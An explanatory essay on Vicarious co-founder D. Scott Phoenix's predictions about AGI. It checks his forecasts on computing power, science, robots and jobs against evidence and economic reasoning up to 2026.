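# D. Scott Phoenix on how AGI would transform society, work and abundance

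## Scott Phoenix, Vicarious and what he meant by AGI

D. Scott Phoenix (born 1982) is an American entrepreneur and investor. In 2010 he co-founded Vicarious, a company set up to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks a human can. He led it until 2022, when he sold it to Alphabet, Google's parent company. He is now a partner at the venture capital firm Fifty Years. In interviews and talks since 2011 he has argued that AGI, which he also calls human-level AI, would be the last invention people need to make, that it would solve problems such as curing cancer and producing cheap energy, and that it was worth building soon.

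### Vicarious

Phoenix started his first company at 16, according to Heilbronner, an executive coach who recorded a podcast with him. He graduated from the University of Pennsylvania in 2007 with a degree in computer science and entrepreneurship, then ran Frogmetrics, which made touchscreen customer surveys and went through the startup programme Y Combinator in 2008. After working as an entrepreneur-in-residence at the venture firm Founders Fund, he started Vicarious with Dileep George, a neuroscientist and AI researcher. George had co-founded Numenta, another AI research company.

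Phoenix put Vicarious's first funding at under $10 million in a television interview in February 2011, transcribed in Bloomberg's *Scott Brown & Dileep George, Co-Founders, Vicarious Systems* (2012), which gives his surname as Brown. He said an AI company did not need much capital because its main cost was researchers. Good Ventures (2012), the investment firm of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, led a $15 million round in 2012. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were among the investors who put in $40 million in 2014, and Jeff Bezos joined soon after. Vicarious had raised more than $250 million by the time it was sold, according to *D. Scott Phoenix*, a profile by Intrinsic, the Alphabet company that bought it. Vicarious was a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian company form that lets directors pursue a stated social purpose alongside profit. Its investors were also prepared to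 wait, as ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* gave 2031 as a possible date for the first full product.

In October 2013, Vicarious announced its best-known result, software that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to tell people from programs. It recognised 90% or more of the characters after training on a single style. Luis von Ahn, a pioneer of the CAPTCHA, was unimpressed and pointed to some 50 similar claims since 2003. In the World Economic Forum's August 2015 Q&A, *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter*, Phoenix called the puzzle a kind of visual Turing test that checked whether the company had the right hypotheses about how brains see. The journal *Science* published the method in 2017.

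That year the company also showed a program that played the Atari game Breakout. It used "schema networks", which represent cause and effect within a game so that the program can cope when the layout changes. Fifty Years later wrote that Vicarious had beaten DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at Atari, but the result was narrower than that. A schema network might transfer its skill to a game of Pong with the paddles moved, but not from Pong to a shooting game.

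Phoenix had told ZDNet that anything Vicarious sold would be a side effect of its research, but the company's business became supplying robots to manufacturers and logistics firms as a service. It came to describe itself as a "turnkey robotics solution integrator". In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robotics company, bought Vicarious for an undisclosed price, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Alphabet's Intrinsic acquires robotic software firm Vicarious for undisclosed sum* (2022). Phoenix joined Intrinsic with a team of engineers and business staff, while his co-founder George went to DeepMind with a smaller group. Phoenix spent about a year as Intrinsic's chief product and revenue officer. He became a partner at Fifty Years in 2023, according to Zonebourse's *David Phoenix*, and now helps founders start companies based on new science and engineering.

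Vicarious did not build AGI, so Phoenix's forecasts about it have to stand on their reasoning and not on a working system.

### Two definitions of AGI

Phoenix thought "AI" was a slippery term because people stop applying it to a problem once a program solves it, and sellers can attach it to a spam filter or a window-cleaning gadget. In High's *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel* (2016), an interview for Forbes, he described his own goal more exactly. He wanted a program that, given the sensory experience a person has between birth and adulthood, would learn "the same concepts" and have the same abilities.

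Two years later, in PBS's *The Futurists* (2018), he defined AGI by how it would think. He said the AI of the day matched each new thing against a large set of data. AGI would reason about cause and effect, come up with new ideas, imagine many possible futures and choose its actions accordingly.

A machine could meet one of these definitions but not the other. The Forbes definition covers both the data a system learns from and the ability it reaches, so a program that needed a thousand lifetimes of reading to reach adult competence would fail it, however capable it became. The PBS definition puts no limit on the data. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they don't meet the Forbes definition. How well they meet the PBS one is debatable. The difference matters less for Phoenix's predictions about society,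 because they depend on what AGI could do, not on how it learned.

Under either definition, he did not want AGI to be a copy of a person. He told PBS that the Wright brothers had not set out to replicate birds, which do all kinds of things that have nothing to do with flying. Working out the best way to research a cancer cure takes intelligence, but not anger or vengefulness.

Narrow AI, by contrast, is built for one kind of task. In Freethink's *Five insights*, Phoenix compared systems such as Apple's assistant Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner to insects, because they run a limited program in a familiar environment and stop working if someone changes the rules slightly. He gave the World Economic Forum the example of a beetle that lives in ants' nests and eats the workers and larvae. The ants are helpless because the beetle imitates the sounds of a queen, although it neither looks nor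 behaves like one. Self-driving cars, he said, had a similar weakness in unfamiliar parking garages. He told ZDNet that Apple could not simply set Siri to play the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which IBM's Watson had won, but would have to start almost from nothing.

The insect comparison suited the products of 2015 but fits current language models less well. A single model can write software, translate and answer questions about law, and its failures are uneven, whereas an ant fails completely outside its narrow range of tasks.

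### The last invention

Phoenix said the idea came to him in the shower when he was about 20. He told Freethink he was ranking the things he might do with his life by how much joy they would bring when it occurred to him that human-level AI would be the last invention anyone would need to create.

Phoenix reasoned that inventions come from people thinking about problems, and that a human-level AI could do any thinking a person can. Whoever built one could therefore use it to make all later inventions, and working directly on any other problem would be a slower way to solve it. He told Heilbronner that once you build such an AI, "you've solved all the other problems".

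Taken literally, that argument is incomplete, because a machine that merely equals a person adds one inventor to a world of billions. The argument also needs speed and numbers. Phoenix addressed speed on PBS, where he called AGI "a brain in a box" that thinks faster than anyone's. The mathematician I. J. Good had used the phrase "last invention" in 1965 with a stronger premise, a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Phoenix's argument requires only that the machine match a person, provided that it is fast and its owners can run a great many copies. He also has to assume that a shortage of thought is the main limit on invention. His claim in Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence* about solving problems such as cancer and fusion power in "hours or days" depends heavily on that assumption.

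After settling on the goal, he worried that he might be 100 or even 500 years too early. Five trends persuaded him that he was not. Computing power was growing, and scientists understood the brain better, helped by fast, high-resolution imaging of neural tissue. Data sets, experienced people and capital were also becoming available. In 2011, George told Bloomberg that a revolution in robotics might come in about ten years and, if everything went well, "real human-like intelligence" within about 15, or by about 2026.

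### The 2031 computing forecast

In 2016 Phoenix put a number on the first of those trends. By 2031, he predicted, the fastest computing system would perform more operations per second than there were neocortical neurons in all the people then alive. (The neocortex is the outer part of the brain that handles perception, language and reasoning.) A person has roughly 16 billion neurons there, and about 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so the threshold is

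16 × 10⁹ × 7.4 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second.

This was cautious compared with what he had told the World Economic Forum a year earlier, that computers improve a thousandfold about every ten years. The fastest supercomputer of 2016 ran at about 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate of improvement, the fastest one would have been near the threshold by 2026.

AI data centres passed the threshold even sooner, at least by one way of counting. The research group Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines one H100-equivalent as the peak performance of an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The method notes to *Largest AI Data Center* explain that the count uses 8-bit arithmetic, and an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ of these operations per second. Colossus 1, the largest site in September 2024, had 100,000 H100-equivalents, or about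 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which put it above the threshold seven years early. Meta's Prometheus had 760,000 in late May 2026, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than ten times the threshold.

Phoenix's forecast named no precision. Counted at low precision, the relevant measure for AI work, it was right and too conservative. A strict judge could still dispute this, because supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about thirty times slower, and 760,000 of them would reach only about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Peak figures also overstate what the chips in a data centre achieve together on one job.

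The forecast is good for hardware but a poor guide to intelligence. Operations per second measure how fast a machine does arithmetic, whether it is running a language model or multiplying random numbers. One operation is also not equivalent to one neuron, which has thousands of connections and can fire many times a second. Phoenix himself told the World Economic Forum that processing power was only "the first prerequisite", that plenty of it already sat underused, and that the harder task was to understand and replicate what the neocortex does.

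### The bet on the brain

Vicarious approached that task through neuroscience. Most other groups were using artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. Phoenix regarded these as very rough approximations of the brain, left over from the 1970s and 1980s. Neuroscience had advanced in the 30 years since, but machine learning had not caught up, and he described Vicarious as "arbitrage" between the two fields. He was more interested in the brain's principles than its anatomy, and talked to ZDNet about finding the "lift, thrust, and friction of intelligence". The company favoured systems with feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, and systems that learn by acting in the world instead of from labelled photographs.

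The large advances came from researchers on the other side, who made neural networks much bigger and trained them on much more data, which produced the language models of the 2020s. Four of Phoenix's five reasons for optimism (computing power, data, people and capital) proved sound, though he badly underestimated how much capital would be involved. The fifth, brain imaging, contributed little. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site in November 2026 as the one Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle. Its capacity was about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average.

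Losing this bet is a reason to doubt Phoenix's judgment about research methods. It weakens his forecasts about society much less, because they assume that someone has built AGI, by whatever method.

### The record of his remarks

Most of Phoenix's statements on these subjects come from short interviews, and the quality of the text varies. The World Economic Forum piece appeared under his own name. PBS's captions cover the 2018 conversation at length but contain obvious mistakes, such as "elected sticks" for "electronics", and Bloomberg attached a warning about errors to its 2011 transcript. ZDNet and Fortune each quoted him in a reporter's article. The Fortune piece, Mangalindan's *In development* (2015), likened the company's goal to the talking software in the film *Her*. Freethink's two pages are undated and contain excerpts from a much longer filming session. The Forbes interview exists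 as an article and as unabridged audio, which Metis Strategy's *Scott Phoenix, Co-Founder of Vicarious* (2016) lists.

Other conversations are available only as recordings with summaries. The Sunday Times' *Vicarious founder Scott Phoenix* lists timestamps for "why Elon Musk is wrong" and for what society looks like when AI takes over, which shows that he discussed these subjects but not what he concluded. The episode notes to Kan's *Scott Phoenix*, a podcast by a friend of Phoenix, also give his topics without his conclusions. The description of This Week in Startups' clip *Scott Phoenix on how Deepmind differs from his company* (May 2016) mentions a focus on imagination and little else.

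The dated text interviews run from 2011 to 2018, when Phoenix was running a company that depended on investors' patience and nobody had yet seen what large language models could do. His more recent public remarks go further. According to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted, he told the audience at the 2026 TED conference in Vancouver that they would one day choose to have a computer chip in the brain. He said they would resist for a while, as they had with the smartphone, and then give in, because the next major transition was "the merger of humans and AI".

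## Why he expected AGI to speed up science and create abundance

Phoenix expected AGI to do research far faster than people can, and AI-controlled robots to do the physical work that people are too few and too slow to do. He thought that together these would bring abundance, meaning cheap and plentiful goods, energy and medical care. He explained the research part most fully when Freethink asked him how human-level AI would cure cancer.

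### The cancer argument

Phoenix began with the work a human cancer researcher has to do. She reads the existing research and builds a mental model of what is happening in the disease. She then tests different treatments on cancer cells in the lab and updates her model based on the results.

An AI, he argued, could do all of this on a much larger scale. It would read every article ever written about cancer and about the human body, and would understand how the body's systems interact. It would then think up experiments and run them in parallel, without sleeping, using 800,000 robotic arms in a giant warehouse. The machine need not be any smarter than a person. It would think "30,000 years worth of thoughts" every second, and it would control a million arms instead of two. (He gave both figures for the arms in the same conversation.)

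He concluded there that such a machine would bring much faster progress on something like cancer. In the other Freethink piece he went further, saying that AI could help solve cancer, fusion power and cheap space travel in "hours or days". He told PBS in 2018 that AGI should in theory be able to solve any problem within human reach, and mentioned cleaning up radioactive waste and treating Ebola.

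### What his numbers imply

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so a machine that does 30,000 years of thinking in one second is faster than a person by a factor of

30,000 × 3.16 × 10⁷ ≈ 9.5 × 10¹¹,

or about a trillion. Phoenix did not explain where the figure came from, and it is hard to square with his own forecast for 2031, which set a computer's operations per second against the number of neocortical neurons in everyone alive. Suppose, very generously, that one operation per second could stand in for one neuron. The computer would then do the thinking of 7.4 billion people at once, which comes to about 235 years of thought per second.

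A million arms is as many as 500,000 people have. Since the arms work all 168 hours of the week, they would match about 2.1 million people on a 40-hour week, if each arm is as quick and deft as a human one.

On Phoenix's own figures, the arms would limit the pace of the work, because even a laboratory that large would be very slow compared with the AI running it. If each arm took ten seconds over a step, such as moving a drop of liquid from one tube to another, the warehouse would complete 100,000 steps a second. The AI would have more than three months of thinking time for each step.

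### Waiting for experiments

Engineers call the slowest step in a process the bottleneck, because it limits the whole however fast the other steps become. Computer scientists have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If experiments take up a share *w* of a project's time, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

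In a hypothetical ten-year project that spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments, instant thought would remove the other six years and leave four, making the project 2.5 times faster. If thinking became only a thousand times faster, the project would take four years and about two days, so it hardly matters whether Phoenix's figure of a trillion was right.

The robotic arms gave Phoenix a partial answer, because they would also shorten the four years. Much of the waiting in a laboratory is for a technician or an instrument to become free, while samples sit in a freezer. If such waits made up three of the four years, enough arms could cut the project to little more than a year.

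But arms can't make a tumour grow faster in a mouse. Doctors who want to know whether patients are alive five years after a treatment have to wait five years, however many patients they enrol. They can look at earlier signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks, but they then risk approving a drug that shrinks tumours without lengthening lives. Drug development can take most of a career. R&D World describes Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of the drug company Novo Nordisk as one of the scientists who spent more than three decades turning the biology of the hormone GLP-1 into Ozempic. Faster thinking might have saved many of those years, but the drug would still have had to go through trials in patients.

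Taken literally, "hours or days" is too short for producing a cancer cure that doctors have shown to work. It's more plausible as the time the AI would need to work out what to try. In that time it might produce a promising drug, or plans for a fusion reactor or a cheaper rocket, which someone would then have to test and build.

### Fewer experiments

The best reply Phoenix could make is that better models would reduce the number of experiments needed. Researchers run many experiments because they don't understand a disease well enough to predict the results. An AI that had read everything and understood how the body's systems fit together could skip experiments whose results it could predict and choose the ones that would teach it most.

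A better model would save time by reducing the number of rounds of experiments a project needs. Scientists need the results of one round to plan the next, so the rounds can't all run at once. Suppose a project takes ten rounds of three months each, or two and a half years. A better model might let the AI finish in three rounds, or nine months, while more arms would only let it test more things within each round. Neither would shorten a round, because its length depends on how fast the cells or animals grow.

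Protein design offers some support for the reply. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body, so a common early step in developing them is to design a new protein, called a binder, that sticks to the target.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, measures how often such designs work. Claude models found binders for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound. The task had historically taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

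At these rates a laboratory can find a binder with a handful of tests, but it still has to run them. A binder is also far from being a medicine, which must be safe, survive in the body and help the patient. In an account of its work with the longevity company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI cautioned that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because it is unclear whether better scores mean more useful proteins.

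Phoenix could extend this reply by supposing that the AI simulates the body so well that experiments become unnecessary, but the simulation would have to learn from experimental data. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that larger and more complex experiments need more complex models, and that the data to train those models are hard to get. An AI might eventually make experiments unnecessary, but it would have to do a great deal of laboratory work first.

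### AI in science in 2026

Hall reports that AI has already solved some open problems in mathematics, and AI companies now generate proofs to show what their models can do in science. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules without a laboratory, but to check what a newly designed protein does, a laboratory has to make it and test it in something alive. Phoenix hoped for breakthroughs like those in mathematics, but his examples all needed laboratories or factories.

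Biology has moved more slowly, which Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes to its dependence on real-world lab work. The reading and thinking in Phoenix's cancer argument have already become much faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems that make hypotheses and interpret data: Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Each did in hours what would typically take a team weeks or months. Robin found a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that blinds many older people, but researchers still have to test whether such treatments work.

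The best evidence on how this affects working scientists comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. It surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's work.

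These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall points out that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Still, one would expect a growing backlog if ideas had become easier to produce but not to test. The backlog also suggests that Phoenix was wrong to treat thought as the main shortage, at least in the experimental sciences.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) tries to put numbers on the difference between fields. Its researchers classified about 207,000 research sessions, surveyed 528 scientists and built an economic model of how much more research a fixed budget could produce. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports these results:

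| Field | Output with current AI, widely adopted | Output if AI did all non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

If AI did all the non-physical work, the estimated gain for biology and materials science would also be three to four times, because researchers in these fields spend about 40% of their time on physical tasks. The ten-year illustration used the same share but gave a gain of 2.5 times, because it measured how soon one project would finish. Anthropic's model measures total output, and a laboratory that saves money on thinking can presumably spend some of it on more experiments.

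All of these figures come from a model, and nobody has observed such gains. The model also leaves out much of the cost of equipment and materials. A fourfold increase in biology would still be extraordinary by historical standards, but it would fall far short of "hours or days".

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They asked respondents to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026), so the answers are forecasts and don't measure any speed-up so far.

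This makes Phoenix's warehouse of robotic arms more important than his trillionfold thinker, and a small version of the warehouse now exists. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) describes a common way for AI agents to operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel and around the clock. Connecting a laboratory's instruments usually takes weeks or months, and the company reports that its standard cuts this to hours or minutes. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can still automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

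### Robots

Phoenix told PBS that robotics excited him more than AGI because it was "actually within reach". He said people had put together nearly everything in the room where he was speaking, and had built the building too. How much a society can make therefore depends on how many people it has, how fast they work and how well they coordinate. He thought robots could raise all of these limits and so "dramatically accelerate the pace of human progress".

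He based his vision of what AGI could bring on *The Jetsons*, a 1960s cartoon about a future family with a robot maid. He wanted "floating cities and flying cars and talking computers", and thought civilisation could achieve them.

Fifty Years used the phrase "Star Trek future" to describe a future with unlimited clean energy and an end to ageing when it announced Phoenix as a partner. The phrase shouldn't be used to interpret his interviews. Phoenix told Freethink that one person might invent something that "dramatically doubles the human lifespan", but he was talking about what ambitious people could do, not about AGI.

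Phoenix thought it paradoxical that robots were so rare. He told PBS that the motors, plastics, cameras and electronics were all cheap, but nobody owned a robot because no AI could control one well enough to make it useful. Only a handful of companies had once owned computers, and now people carried them in their pockets. He expected robots to follow the same path until they were "more common than cell phones". The website of his company, Vicarious, predicted that robots would be as commonplace and easy to use as mobile phones "in fifteen years". Alphabet bought the company in 2022, so the fifteen years will end by about 2037 at the latest.

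In PYMNTS's *Vicarious*, an interview during the COVID-19 pandemic, he compared buying a factory robot to buying a computer in 1965. A custom engineering firm spent a year on the robot, which could only do one thing. He thought technology changed quickly because data ("bits") is easy to move, while physical goods ("atoms") are hard to move. If robots made physical goods easy to move too, buildings and infrastructure could change almost as fast as software.

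Robots could lower prices by more than the wages they replace directly. Suppose wages on the building site make up 40% of the cost of a house. Robots that cost almost nothing to run would remove that 40%. But people also make the bricks, drive the trucks and mine the ore for the steel, and robots could do much of that work too, as well as make more robots. The price would keep falling until it consisted mostly of the cost of things that labour can't supply, such as land.

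The controlling AI was not quite the only thing missing. Even cheap parts would be expensive at the scale Phoenix imagined. If a robot arm cost $5,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, his million arms would cost $5 billion, not counting the instruments, cells and chemicals they would need. The parts also have to work together. In Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots*, Xia described how much trouble robotics teams have getting a system running, because they must buy arms, cameras, computers and cables and set them all up.

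Matthew Johnson-Roberson (2026), a roboticist and dean at Vanderbilt University, argues that robotics lacks the simple learning objective that let language models improve so quickly. A language model learns by predicting the next word, and every page of existing text contains the right answers. There is no comparable record of how hard to grip a wet plate. Some companies are therefore putting robots in homes to collect data, hoping for what Science Friday calls a "ChatGPT moment", but nobody knows yet whether this will work.

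In 2018 Phoenix asked his PBS hosts how many robots with arms they had seen, and answered "zero" for them. In May 2026 Johnson-Roberson was still explaining why people could not look out of the window and see robots everywhere. Phoenix had also conceded to PBS that robots would not be able to handle building sites soon, because every building and its terrain are different, which means the floating cities are some way off.

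His forecast about robots doesn't come due for years, but he seems to have been wrong about the order in which robots and AI would advance. He thought useful robots were within reach and AGI was more distant, and Vicarious's roadmap put general-purpose robots before human-level AI. Since then, AI has solved open problems in mathematics, while robots remain rare outside factories and warehouses. This matters for his hopes about cancer too, because AI's reasoning has advanced well ahead of robots' ability to do physical work.

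## What he said about jobs and who would share the gains

Phoenix wanted machines to do most of the work that people now do, but he said less about what would happen to those people. His remarks on jobs date from 2014 to 2018. In 2016 he discussed the possibility that AI would replace more jobs than it created, and in 2018 he argued that people would become more important over time.

### Remarks from 2014 to 2016

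Phoenix spoke to the Wall Street Journal in March 2014, when Vicarious raised $40 million. He said he told investors that people were "doing a lot of things that computers should be able to do", according to The Register's *Zuckerberg, Musk and Fake Steve Jobs invest in secretive AI firm* (2014). The company wanted to eventually build computers that could do most current jobs. The Washington Times (2014) quoted his description of a computer that thinks like a person, "except it doesn't have to eat or sleep". Such a machine would replace a worker, whereas most earlier tools needed a worker to use them.

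By January 2015 he was citing jobs that few people would fight to keep. He told Mangalindan that AI support would be "incredibly valuable" for work that was very dangerous for humans, such as cleaning up the Fukushima reactor, treating Ebola patients and building infrastructure on Mars. Automation is easiest to defend in such cases, since a nurse who no longer has to enter an Ebola ward is safer and may well keep her job. But a robot able to nurse Ebola patients could also nurse people with broken hips. Phoenix told ZDNet that he wanted one system able to do "the full range of tasks that humans are able to do", which would extend automation well beyond dangerous work.

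According to High, who interviewed Phoenix for Forbes in April 2016, they discussed the possibility that AI will destroy more jobs than it creates, and what new economic and social arrangements might reduce the harm. High doesn't name these arrangements in his published summary, so we can't conclude from it that Phoenix supported a basic income or any other particular scheme.

### Three thousand years of tools

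Phoenix gave his fullest argument about jobs to PBS in April 2018. When Amy Holmes, a host, asked whether he wanted robots to take her job, he said yes and added that the future of work needed a much bigger conversation. He said one thing gave him comfort, although "maybe this is wrong".

He argued that for 3,000 years people have been making contraptions that do more work in less time, such as the wheel and the printing press. A job that once took five people a day now takes one person a couple of hours. Yet there are more people than ever, they live better than ever, and they do more kinds of jobs.

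With an eight-hour day, his example cuts 40 hours of work to two, which makes each worker 20 times as productive. The number of workers a trade needs depends on how much its customers buy and how long each item takes to make:

workers needed ∝ quantity sold × hours per item.

A trade that becomes 20 times as productive keeps all its workers only if it sells 20 times as much. Sales might grow that much if the price falls far enough, as happened with printed books. Otherwise some workers must find something else to do. Phoenix argues that enough new kinds of work have always appeared. The record supports him over the long run, but that is less comforting for people who lose their jobs in the meantime.

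### Bank tellers

His example was the cash machine, which many people had expected to put bank tellers out of work. He told PBS that the machines took over deposits and withdrawals, work that made banks no money, and freed staff to sell mortgages and credit cards, which were profitable. Branches became more profitable as a result, so banks opened more of them, and he said there were now more tellers "than there have ever been".

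The economist James Bessen had made this example well known. On his account, the average urban branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, but cheaper branches led banks to open 43% more of them in urban areas. Together these changes give

1.43 × 13/20 ≈ 0.93,

or a fall of about 7% in urban teller jobs. Without the new branches the fall would have been 35%. Across the country, the number of tellers held up while cash machines spread.

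Phoenix correctly described how this worked, but he was wrong about 2018. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s and fewer than 500,000 by the time he spoke, and the decline continued. The Burning Glass Institute's *Introducing: BGInsights* reports that tellers made up nearly 5% of the more than 7 million people working in US financial services in 2023, which comes to about 350,000.

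Online and mobile banking probably explain much of the fall. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, but banking apps give customers less reason to visit them. The example therefore supports the view that automating part of a job can preserve it for decades, until another technology removes the need for the rest, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Phoenix drew.

PBS SoCal, PBS's Los Angeles station, titled a clip of the conversation *How AI Is Actually A Job Creator*, a bolder claim than Phoenix's argument supported. He told the hosts that the effects were unpredictable and that he didn't know what would happen. He thought the "strict pessimist case" lacked nuance, and he wanted people to watch the matter closely.

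Research on other occupations supports his view that the effects are hard to predict. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, two occupations in which computers took over routine tasks. Accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% and their employment fell by 32% as the work became more specialised. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% and their employment grew by 175% as the work became easier to enter. Because pay and employment moved in opposite directions, looking at only one of them would give a misleading picture of how each occupation fared.

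### Near-term AI and AGI

The main difficulty with Phoenix's argument is that it relies on examples of tools that left people something to do. Tellers kept their jobs because a cash machine could count out banknotes but couldn't sell a mortgage. AGI, by his definition, could sell the mortgage, and it could also do any new job created to replace the old ones, so long as the job needed only intelligence and, for physical work, a capable robot.

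The economist Wassily Leontief made a similar point in the 1980s by comparing workers to horses. For thousands of years, better ploughs and carriages had made horses more useful. Someone in 1900 could have concluded from this that horses would always have work, but then tractors and cars replaced them. Unlike horses, people can vote, own property and spend money. These differences affect whether people would share in the wealth, but don't guarantee anyone a job.

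Phoenix may have meant his reassurance to cover only the AI of the near future. When PBS's other host, Michael Gerson, asked how to help people who couldn't adapt, Phoenix replied that a great deal of work was beyond robots "in any near-term way". He added that AI was not a "cure-all" that would suddenly leave humans with nothing to do, and that the change was "much more incremental" and "much more narrow". This description fits narrow AI, which he had distinguished from AGI earlier in the conversation. He had told the World Economic Forum in 2015 that "no great thing is ever created suddenly", and that this was probably truer of AI than of most technologies.

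On that reading, his remarks of 2016 and 2018 are compatible, because AI could create plenty of work for a while and still eventually replace more jobs than it creates. But his statement to PBS that humans "will get more important over time" doesn't fit, because he put no time limit on it. If AGI can do everything people do at work, people could become more important only in some other sense, such as deciding what the machines should be for. He didn't explain which sense he meant.

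Holmes asked about someone in their mid-forties whose job had just disappeared and who couldn't retrain for a new field. Phoenix answered with his general point about gradual change, which would at least give people time to adjust, but he didn't say what that person should do.

*Workforce in motion*, a report for the consultancy McKinsey by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how many people could be in that position. Like Phoenix, they think the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. But they estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations (between 6 million and 16 million) may have to move to new ones. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid 40% of the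 workforce. These projections assume that plenty of jobs will still need people.

### Would people still have work?

Comparative advantage is economists' standard reason for thinking that people would still have work alongside machines that were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write either 100 contracts or 20 lesson plans in an hour, while a person can write one of either. Each lesson plan the AI writes means five fewer contracts, while each one a person writes means only one fewer. If there are too few AI systems to do all the work, it makes sense for them to write the contracts and for people to write the lesson plans.

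That gives people work but not necessarily a living wage. If anyone can rent another AI system for $1 an hour and it writes 20 lesson plans in that time, nobody will pay a person more than five cents to write one.

Those five cents would go far on things the AI makes. At a cent each, they would buy five contracts, when the same hour of work used to produce only one. But they wouldn't cover rent, because someone earning five cents an hour would need 20,000 hours to pay $1,000, and a month has only about 730. Rents might fall too, but the owners of the AI systems would be bidding for the same land.

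The argument from comparative advantage therefore works best while AI is scarce, but Phoenix expected AI to be cheap and plentiful. As more of the abundance he forecast arrived, people would be less able to rely on wages to buy whatever remained scarce.

In a related argument, Flo Crivello, who runs the AI assistant company Lindy, told Reason that it's a mistake to think the economy contains a fixed amount of work, because "human needs and wants are infinite". This is a good answer to the worry that every task a machine takes over leaves one fewer for people. But unlimited wants don't guarantee jobs for people if machines can do the new work as well as the old.

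A better reason to expect some jobs to survive is that customers are paying partly for a human to do them. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still watch humans play. Patients may want a human nurse, and parents may want a human teacher, even if a machine is as competent.

Nobody knows how many jobs this could support, and tastes can change. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about "transformative" AI, considers people whose job is to find out what customers want and explain it to technical systems. It estimates that an AI-driven operation of this kind might need 40% to 80% fewer people, and predicts that even the remaining jobs will dwindle as customers get used to dealing with the AI directly.

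### The job market in 2026

AI in 2026 is much more capable than anything Phoenix's PBS hosts had seen, and the clearest signs of trouble are in office work. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. RAISE US is a non-profit that helps workers retrain and is backed by two dozen major companies and philanthropies (The Rockefeller Foundation, *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US*, 2026).

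The report found that the US had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that employers had never hired the missing workers, rather than laying them off.

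They also cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, because interest rates had risen and companies had cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The timing supports this caution. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do far less than current models, so AI is unlikely to have caused much of the early decline.

Their figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence of AI's effect. In the year to June 2026, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but had hardly changed across the broader economy. Industries that adopt AI early may differ in other ways, such as how much they over-hired, but this is what one would expect if AI were taking over the routine tasks employers used to give beginners. The researchers worried that young people would lose the chance to gain experience. Today's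 senior staff could then keep their jobs but have few successors.

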